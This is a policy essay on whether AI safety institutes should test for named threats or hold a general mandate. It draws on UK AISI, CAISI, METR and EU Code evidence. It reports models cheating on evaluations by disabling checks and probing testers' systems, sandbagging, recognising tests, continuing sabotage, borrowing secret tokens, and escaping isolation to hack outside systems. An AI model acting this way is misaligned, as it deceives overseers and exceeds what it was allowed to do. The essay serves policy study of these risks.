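A finding about a named threat can go straight to an agency that knows how to respond. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) describes how this could work under existing American law. A developer gives its model to the institute two or three weeks before release. If tests show that the model would expose hospitals or local governments to attack, the institute tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director decides that a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, the director can use an existing emergency fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, network protection and the search for intruders. Imminence is hard to establish when no attacker has yet appeared, although Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify. The director would have much less basis for a decision if the institute reported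 only that a model was more capable than expected, without saying who might use it against whom.

UK AISI already tracks a named threat, AI-enabled hacking, partly so that the National Cyber Security Centre can advise businesses. It also measures how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. In the summer of 2026, it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A security manager who reads that a closed model can break into a certain kind of system can therefore plan on roughly four to seven months to fix such systems.

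Tests drift toward whatever is easy to measure. The laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work was a large part of what held novices back in 2025. Yet NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from that December, describes the institute's biology evaluations as covering "computational chemical and biological capabilities", such as predicting and designing molecules. These capabilities are a real concern, especially with expert attackers, but they are also the part of biology that a tester can check at a desk. Laboratory trials are rare, slow and mostly very small. Two earlier ones had eight and ten participants. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while the American review of new models lasts at most 30 days. The best evidence will therefore usually arrive after the decision it should have informed, and officials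 will rely on quizzes and paper exercises.

Cyber tests have a milder form of the problem. Isolated tasks and undefended networks are easier to build than a realistic simulation of a company with alert staff, and models that cheat make scores on even these simpler tests less reliable. UK AISI is adding active defences to its simulations, which should help.

Supporters of testing for named threats can answer that a good threat model at least shows which tasks nobody has tested. Readers of the biology studies can identify the gap between on-screen tests and laboratory work because they have a chain of tasks to compare the studies with. This answer is fair if the institute publishes the chain, or at least records which parts it skipped. The January 2025 guide asks developers for this kind of analysis. It recommends quick tests mainly for ruling danger out, and slower, more precise work when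 the first results are worrying or unclear. The claim that officials can measure a threat and act on it is already largely true for hacking, but is still more of an aim in biology.

### Knowledge that only governments have

To choose the right bottleneck, a tester needs to know what attackers have tried and why they failed, and much of that information is secret. The American guide says that information about chemical and biological weapons may be "closely guarded" and that AI developers may lack both the expertise to assess the risk and access to people who have it.

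The US AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 and chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. A company could hire a retired weapons scientist, but it could not assemble this group, and most of the members could not tell a company what they know.

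Governments have no such monopoly on the steps after the first two, though. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial, with a co-author from METR. Lyptus Research found its own security experts. Once a good threat model exists, any competent group with enough money can run the trial. For hacking, even the threat model draws heavily on the work of private security companies, which see attacks every day.

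Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the specialists have misjudged which task is the bottleneck, the institute may accurately measure the wrong thing, and outside scientists who could spot the error will never see the assumption. The guide recommends using real data, case studies and expert opinion to find gaps in a threat profile, but few people can read a classified profile to look for them.

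If the claim about secret knowledge is right, governments should have specialist teams with security clearances, but that is little reason to give the rest of an institute's staff a threat-specific mandate. Governments have other rare advantages. In July 2026 UK AISI published early lessons from testing the systems that several leading AI companies use to monitor the AI they run internally. Rival companies are unlikely to give each other that kind of access, and the subject is not on any list of weapons threats.

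### A duty that others can check

A legislative committee can ask an institute whether it tested a model for help with chemical weapons before release, and what it found. Asking whether the institute has minimised surprise is much harder. When the British institute changed its name, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, naming the weapons and crimes the institute would focus on. The committee can now ask about progress on each.

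The American guide shows how detailed such a duty could be. Under it, developers should record their list of threat profiles, how they chose them, why they think the list covers enough and how they will update it. They should also compare their earlier predictions with what happened after similar models were released. A government could require its own institute to keep the same records, and an auditor could check them. Requiring a plan for updates would partly address the worry that a list goes out of date.

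The public can't hold officials to a list of threats, however short, without knowing what is on it or whether a model passed. So far, American practice has been secretive. The review under the June 2026 order covers about the narrowest subject of any such arrangement in the world, but its threshold is secret. In September the government sent the nonprofit Protect Democracy 132 pages in response to its request for records on the testing framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026), subtitled "Very partly", shared the first page. Its author, Gary Marcus, is a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. In October the government withheld the framework itself.

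Another weakness of a published list is that it protects officials as well as binding them. A director who has tested for every named danger has a complete defence if the harm comes from an unlisted one. This gives the institute a reason to spend spare time on a fifth cyber test rather than on something odd that a junior researcher noticed. Few institutes can block a release, so their duty ends when they report their findings. Legislators would need to question whoever received the report separately.

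The duty to test still has value, but most of that value comes from deadlines and publication, which any kind of mandate could include. A law could require an institute with a general mandate to test every major model within a month and publish what it looked for. Such a duty is easier to write for named threats, because everyone can agree on whether a test for a particular danger took place.

### Did a narrow remit save the American institute?

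In early 2025 the American institute nearly lost most of its staff. On the first day of the new administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation, a status that covers recent hires and some people who have changed jobs. Almost everyone at the institute was on probation, but the dismissals did not happen there. Ball wrote the essay to explain why the institute was worth keeping.

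Ball noticed that many people in Washington believed the institute was trying to make AI "woke" or censor its output, although as far as Ball knew it had never published anything of that kind. Its parent agency, NIST, had written about bias and misinformation, and Google's Gemini had produced historically absurd pictures that critics blamed on AI safety policy. The word "safety" in the institute's name was broad enough to link it to both. On this view, the move to named threats in June 2025 rescued the institute by letting the administration denounce "AI safety" while keeping the people who did the tests. FedScoop observed at the time that the body's primary role appeared to be "more or less the same".

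The institute did well afterwards. By December 2025 it had seventeen assignments under the president's AI Action Plan, and as of May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow tests before and after release. These built on earlier agreements that the institute had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions. By the time of the new agreements, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

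But the timing casts doubt on how much of this a narrow remit achieved. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, when the institute had a general mandate. TRAINS also predates the new mission text, although it covered much the same subjects as the later list, plus critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The three newer agreements became public in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. By then the White House was considering a review system for new models, and companies had a strong reason to prefer voluntary tests to compulsory ones, a point Ball and Frazier made to them.

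Britain offers a rough comparison. Microsoft also reached an agreement with UK AISI on 5 May 2026, covering research on society's resilience to AI as well as dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind had deepened its partnership with the institute in December 2025, before Mythos. UK AISI ran a large programme on loss of control throughout, and this did not deter either company.

Funding is also weak evidence for a narrow focus. UK AISI has a broader programme and a budget several times what the American institute had in 2024. The £100 million often associated with the British institute's early days was a starting sum, so today's £66 million a year doesn't mean its budget fell. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million from the British government and its partners for alignment research, a substantial sum for work outside the dangers that ministers named. But British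 politics are different, and an institute with the same programme might not have lasted long in Washington in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the narrow remit helped the American institute through 2025, when it had no crisis to point to, and that Mythos accounts for much of its growth in 2026. The remit also helped it respond to Mythos. When hacking became urgent, the institute already had staff who could test for it and chaired a taskforce that included the NSA. Its list of named threats would have been less useful if the first alarming model had been one that deceived its users.

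The list has not kept the institute out of arguments about speech either. Under the June 2025 statement, it is to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and its work includes measuring "foreign political bias in models". Measuring bias requires someone to decide what counts as bias, and a later administration could apply the same tests to American companies. In Britain, the decision to drop bias also started a dispute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, told reporters that its focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) noted. Seven months later the British institute published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead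 voters, which is closer to political speech than anything on the list of dangers ministers had given it, and the institute has remained open.

Ball saw catastrophic misuse as the institute's urgent job, but wanted it to help create tests for ordinary uses of AI once it had more time and funding. Ball gave the example of a hospital that needs to know whether it can trust a system to update patients' records. Such tests would require an institute that understands what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it, whether or not anyone intends harm.

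## The case for a general mandate

A hospital that lets an AI system update patients' records has to worry about the system's errors as well as hackers. Supporters of a general mandate want governments to think about advanced models in the same way. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy's response to the renaming of the British institute, compares testing only for misuse to worrying about an aircraft's pilot and ignoring the aircraft. The harms that British ministers had listed all have a culprit, such as a fraudster or a weapon-maker, which leaves out a system that malfunctions while running a water supply or a power grid. The Center, a Washington advocacy group, didn't defend all of the old remit and conceded that the value of work on bias "can be debated". It also had no objection to the American institute adopting the new name, provided it kept studying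 faults in AI systems alongside misuse.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American institute, "CAISI+", that would test models for dangerous capabilities, potential use in weapons, deception and power-seeking. Between 40% and 60% of its staff would do technical research, including evaluations, alignment and the study of what goes on inside models. Another 25–35% would work on misuse, weapons and security. The plan's estimated costs are $155–275 million to set up the institute and $67–155 million a year to run it.

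The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants to prevent "more moments of surprise". After Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly assembled a taskforce, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads. Weeks after Mythos was released, the federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to it. The think tank expects more jumps in AI capabilities in biology, robotics and the automation of AI research. It estimates that the American institute, which had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in this area under the president's AI Action Plan.

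None of these groups wants an institute to stop testing for weapons or hacking. They disagree with supporters of a threat list about how much such a list leaves out.

### Dangers missing from the list

A list of named threats cannot include dangers that nobody has foreseen, but this favours a general mandate only if general testing would find new dangers sooner. It might, because dangerous abilities are often ordinary ones put to a new use. UK AISI tests whether models can design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. By 2025, models could find the necessary genetic sequences in online databases even when testers had not said which ones to look for. AISI estimated that AI help might cut the design work from weeks to days, and attributed this mainly to general skills such as searching without guidance and using software tools. Anyone who had seen those skills improve in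 software work would have had a reason to test them in biology.

The usual measure of general capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish at a chosen success rate. The British institute has used 50% and 80% in its hacking tests. METR uses 50%, with more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Testers also measure breadth, the range of subjects in which a model does well.

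The British institute's trends report of December 2025 covers both the length of tasks models can complete and the range of subjects they can handle, and draws on work with more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of hacking tasks that models could finish half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. On questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts. Newer models have gone well past these figures. The fact that scores rose together supports a general mandate, because progress in one subject can serve as a warning about another.

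A general trend gives officials a rough warning that biology deserves a closer look, but they need a specific test to find out how dangerous a model is there. Models that could fetch genetic sequences still struggled to join them in the right order to make a complete plasmid. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. After two weeks of work on the software that connects one model to its tools, the institute raised that model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

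The Mythos episode is also a poor example of a danger missing from a list, because hacking had been on the American institute's list since June 2025. The Institute for Progress itself writes that the government had had more than a year of warning. The government lacked money, access to the model and a plan for who should receive it, and a broader mandate would not have supplied those. A general test suite is also a kind of list, because somebody has to choose the tasks. Task length is a useful measure partly because it depends less on guessing which subject will matter, but the tasks are still mostly about software.

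The think tank's own budget assigns few people to general capability tests because it thinks industry "already excels" at them. The think tank also describes a cheaper institute, costing $26 million a year, that would keep the core tests for weapons, hacking, backdoors and propaganda but drop many secondary tasks. So although the think tank worries about surprise, it would protect tests for named threats first if money were short.

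Governments still have a reason to do some general testing themselves, because private evaluators may not be fully independent of developers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions but warned the public not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". The Institute for Progress accepts a version of this argument and thinks the American institute should run and check some general tests so that there is an independent evaluator.

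### Faults that can cause harm anywhere

A biology test covers one subject, but an AI system that ignores its limits can do so in any job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples from ordinary office work. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own coding system, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had Astra complete that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, although nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it to take the token. The hypothetical Heron behaved the same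 way. A list of weapons and crimes would not have led a tester to look for this behavior in a request about notifications.

OpenAI's exercise is a kind of audit, in which testers go through a large body of normal work to see how often a model does something nobody authorised. The other main way to measure propensity is to build a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, and then change one detail at a time. For example, a model might delete messages that threaten to restrict it. If it stops when testers tell it that people are watching, it was probably sensitive to the chance of being caught. If it stops when they give it a clearer instruction, it may have misunderstood the original one.

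Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), a team at the British institute, did this on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They chose 12 details to vary. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system with aims of its own, such as whether its goals conflicted with its operators'. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, should not change such a system's incentives. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the team built 11 test settings and ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models. Strategic details accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour. Conflicting goals and giving the model an explicit goal each raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

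These results partly support the claim that misalignment is a property of the system. Across many settings, the models behaved somewhat as if they were pursuing aims that conflicted with their users'. But the institute acknowledges that the split between the two halves depends on which details the team chose. A model whose behavior changes this much with its instructions also has no fixed tendency that a tester can measure once.

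UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra went outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some of those runs, it created false identities or tried to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the institute stated more explicitly that internet access was banned, the number fell to 2 in 500. This result is much less reassuring for operators who forget to state such a ban than for those who write careful instructions.

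The argument therefore still holds in a modified form. Misalignment can cause harm in any domain, but how often it does depends on the setting, so an institute has to test in many settings. A government could put "loss of control" on a list of named threats and then fund a single simulation of an AI system escaping from a laboratory. Even if the simulation were very good, the testers would learn little about what the same system would do if it came across a password while working in an accounts department.

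### Cheating on tests

A test measures hacking skill only if the model gets its answer by hacking. CAISI, the American institute, studied how often models cheat instead in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, which NIST published in late 2025. Staff searched old records of AI agents' tests for cheating, defined as solving a task through a gap between what the test is intended to measure and how it actually works. There were too many records to read by hand, so AI reviewers compared each one with a list of known tricks and scored their confidence from 1 to 10. People then confirmed the cases in which the cheating had worked.

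Some models looked up the answers, as when GPT-5 searched the internet for published solutions to hacking puzzles and submitted what it found. Others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a software check fail, but it switched off the check. GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through a particular flaw, but it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The institute's figures are minimums, because its reviewers may have missed cases.

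| Test | What the model should do | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a known flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

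Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI found that every model tried at least once to guess the secret answer to a hacking puzzle, and that no guess was right. The British institute counted attempts in its own hacking tests, so its rates are higher. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

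AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had set up wrongly, so it had no honest solution. A model went outside the test and tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

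Asking a model whether it has cheated doesn't work well. In the British experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of its cheating cases. UK AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating among the models it tested, but CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. That experiment used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, which may explain some of the difference.

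Rates of a few per cent may not change a decision, but cheating can also make a score meaningless. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the figure above 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged, based partly on test results that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

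Supporters of a general mandate conclude from cases like these that institutes must test a model's general behaviour before they can trust its score on a named threat. The cheating studies don't establish this, because an institute that tests only for hacking can deal with cheating by reading the records of its hacking tests, closing the loopholes and stating the rules more clearly. The American institute did its cheating study while under instructions to focus on demonstrable risks. Cheating also tends to make a model look more capable than it is, so an official fooled by it will usually be too cautious.

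The opposite error is more dangerous. If a model fails a test of whether it can help make a pathogen, the failure is reassuring only if the model tried, and the biology score doesn't show whether it did. The model may have been *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on the test. Testers need to know whether it hides abilities in other settings, which requires researchers who study its behaviour in general. UK AISI has found that some models can sandbag when told to, although by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra, when instructed, could underperform in ways that monitors designed to detect sandbagging missed.

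Even so, general tests don't have to come first. If a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, it has the skill, regardless of how it tends to behave. Institutes need the behavioural evidence mainly when a dangerous-capability test is negative and somebody wants to rely on the result.

### From a test to real harm

Propensity tests have drawn criticism because many of the scenarios are contrived. In an Anthropic experiment, models that faced replacement blackmailed a fictional executive. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, described how the team had closed off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He denied that they had told the model to choose that option, since it could always accept being replaced. Researchers at UK AISI were among the critics of such experiments. If testers search for bad behaviour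 until they find it, they learn that it is possible but not how common it is. The behaviour may also have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions.

The newer methods answer part of this. By varying one detail at a time, testers can check whether a misunderstanding explains what they saw. An audit of ordinary work gives a rate: Astra's 34 flags amount to about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with one per 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. There are also now real cases. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's own hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But testers still can't convert a rate of bad behaviour into an amount of harm. A threat model for a cyberattack at least identifies a victim and a loss. When an agent borrows a password, the harm could range from none to disastrous, depending on what the password opens.

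METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it thinks they are still a more important limit than alignment on how much damage a system could do if it escaped control. It expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. This is a good argument for measuring general capability first when time is short. The argument is weaker for systems that work inside an AI company or a power utility, where the operator has already given the system much of the access it would otherwise have to gain.

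### Tests that models recognise

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The British institute, AISI, encountered this problem in April 2026. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes placing four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as researchers inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. In a second test, the institute gave each model the record of a sabotage attempt already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. All four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to.

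Apollo Research had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

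Recognition can also distort results in the other direction. Astra often considered that the British hacking simulation might be fake, and sometimes noticed mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the simulation wasn't real, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. The institute has begun follow-up experiments on this question.

Testers have responded by making tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use models. OpenAI's replay of past tasks goes further because it starts from real conversations. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the genuine record from a pair, that model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks. After OpenAI excluded every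 task in which Astra or its predecessor showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This comparison is fairly convincing, although it can't account for awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

An institute that measures propensity may find a low rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it meant that OpenAI's checks were catching problems. METR wrote that it could worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that testing before release can't settle the question, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. A general mandate that covers misalignment is therefore much less useful without access to training and internal use, which most institutes get only if a company agrees.

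A threat-specific mandate has the same problem, since a model that can recognise a propensity test can presumably recognise a weapons test too. But an uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model, so testers learn something even when the model recognises the test.

### Thresholds and limits

Officials have little guidance on how to act on a propensity result. Nobody has agreed whether a 7% rate of continued sabotage should delay a release, or whether 2 attacks in 500 runs is low enough. Large-scale use makes these decisions harder. If a company ran a million tasks a day like those in OpenAI's replay, Astra's rate would produce more than 600 serious flags daily, perhaps most of them harmless. Uplift trials also need a threshold, but the debate over where to set it is at least about a particular weapon.

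Tests of general capability are more developed than tests of propensity. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI, and METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of it. For propensity, OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely. A government institute could begin in a similar way, by comparing each model's rate of misaligned behavior with that of the previous model and asking for an explanation when it rises. Officials would then have a reason to act without needing to know what rate is safe, though they could miss a slow rise over several models.

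The other practical worry is that a general mandate has no natural limit. Any subject can be described as a capability, and any disappointing output as a failure to act as intended. Supporters mostly deal with this by adding their own limits. The Federation of American Scientists' plan confines the enlarged institute to large-scale risks. The Center for AI Policy wanted to protect research on technical faults and left bias open to debate. These limits make a general mandate considerably narrower than its name suggests, and somebody has to decide what counts as large-scale before testing starts.

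Other critics wanted a different kind of breadth. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, responded to the British renaming by warning about the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and called for safety evaluations to be kept separate from industry partnerships. Others, such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to the loss of work on bias. Biased AI systems can harm minorities, as well as workers whose employers use them to hire or manage people.

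These complaints about bias concern which harms count, whereas the case for a general mandate concerns faults that could lead to harms nobody has specified. A recruitment system can discriminate while doing what its owner built it to do, and a tester who knows which groups to compare can measure the discrimination without any theory of misalignment. A government could address these complaints by adding discrimination to a list of named dangers. The British institute instead has a large programme on loss of control, and ministers have told it not to focus on bias.

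## The case for a general core with specialist teams

A town's emergency planner has to prepare for floods, chemical spills and terrorist attacks, often with a very small staff. Separate plans would repeat one another, because people need warnings, transport and shelter in all three cases. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US emergency agency's guide for planners, describes a single base plan with annexes. An AI safety institute with a mixed mandate would have a similar structure, with a general core that serves everyone and specialist teams for biology, hacking and any other threat the government names.

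### From an emergency plan to an institute

FEMA's *Emergency Operations Plan Format* (1996) recommended a layout in which the base plan cites the legal authority for emergency work, explains the general approach and assigns responsibilities. Functional annexes cover activities that most disasters require. For example, under FEMA's *CPG 101 Functional Annex Content Guide Checklist*, planners should describe other ways of moving people when the usual transport is damaged or overwhelmed. Hazard-specific annexes come last and, according to FEMA's *Structuring the Plan*, describe strategies for a single hazard. They can be short, since a flood annex has to identify the streets that flood first but not explain how to run a shelter.

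An institute's equivalent of the base plan is the part of its mandate that specifies who may see an unreleased model, who can order a test and who receives the report. The shared functions would include providing secure computers and the software that lets a model use tools, making agreements with developers, and having staff check test records for cheating. The biology team would add its own threat models, laboratory access and people with security clearances. The cyber team would add simulated networks and people who know how intruders work.

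Propensity evaluations also belong in the core, because a biology team has to allow for sandbagging and a cyber team has to know whether an agent will stay inside the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which agents with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

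Such an institute would get different results from testing Heron, the hypothetical model that coaches patiently, hacks slowly and borrows passwords. Core staff would notice that Heron can work for days and tell the cyber team, which could then run its tests for longer than a few hours. The core's tests in a mock office would show Heron borrowing passwords. But the institute could still miss Heron's coaching ability, because the model does badly on an automated biology quiz. The biology team would find that ability only if the team could start a human trial without waiting for the core to refer the model.

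The comparison with disaster planning is limited because planners have decades of experience with evacuation, whereas the oldest AI safety institutes are three years old. It is also less clear how much of the institutes' work applies to several dangers at once. If biology and hacking tests share little beyond computers and contracts, a large core would mostly be overhead.

### The EU's Code of Practice

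The main legal example of a mixed approach is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It tells developers what to look for, and the EU's AI Office then has to judge whether they looked properly. The Code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, specifies four "systemic" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
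- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

A developer that signs must assess all four for each model the chapter covers. It must also search for others, as follows:

1. It compiles a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to take account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, and of relevant information from the AI Office.
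2. It analyses the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also analyses the sources, which include what the model can do and what it tends to do.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and adds the four specified ones, whatever the search has found.
4. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, which then guide its tests and its estimate of the danger.

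The second step includes misalignment in the search for every kind of harm, because it treats a model's tendencies as a possible source of any risk. A developer that found its model borrowing passwords would have reason to ask what harm this could cause in a hospital or a bank, even though loss of control already has its own entry. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company document hosted by METR, has the same structure. The company assesses the four specified risks and then looks for others relevant to each model.

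This arrangement relies on developers to search for new dangers, which is a weakness because a company has an obvious reason not to find any in its own product. Some developers have also explained very little about how they chose the dangers they do test for. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reviews company practice, including a framework built on "Critical Capability Levels", Google DeepMind's term for its thresholds. That framework attributed its choice of risks to "early research" and described no formal method. The Code requires a developer to document its search in a report to the AI Office, so an official can at least ask why a risk is missing.

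Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance with the Act in another way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, have it withdrawn or recalled, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

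The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level, even if that risk is not one of the four listed. This is probably a more useful safeguard than the threat of a fine, because the Commission would struggle to prove that a company had not thought hard enough about a danger nobody had named, whereas it could easily prove that a company had skipped a biology test.

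### The November 2026 framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated in Washington in November, would apply the same scale of danger to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has no named author or bill number. It is separate from Senator Maria Cantwell's similarly named October framework, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

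Under the November proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The system would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The agencies would test the hazard levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Separate rules for high-risk military and intelligence uses would require independent tests before deployment. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks.

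A common scale would let officials compare a model's biology result with its hacking result and know what each one requires. But biosafety levels work because scientists can say how a pathogen spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Loss of control has no such agreed measures. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that the term already appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the EU Code, but that policymakers still lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means. Six months is very little time to agree on a meaning and then define levels for it.

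The embedded examiners come closer to a general core than the scale does. An examiner who watches a model's development every day could notice behaviour that isn't on any list, months before the 30-day review under the June 2026 order would begin. But the proposal limits the examiners to national security and has no procedure for adding a fourth hazard. Testing the scale against real incidents might expose a gap, but nobody would be required to fill it.

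Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on advanced AI by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. Leaving a threat off the list of tests would then matter more than it does at today's voluntary institutes, because a developer could treat official clearance as covering dangers nobody had tested.

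### Loss of control as one more list item

The Code and the November proposal both name loss of control, and critics of a mixed mandate could reasonably ask whether naming it defeats the mandate's purpose. A general concern about how systems behave becomes one entry among several, with one team and one set of tests. The biology and cyber teams may then treat misalignment as somebody else's job. For example, the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a single item in a definition that also covers conduct amounting to murder, extortion or theft.

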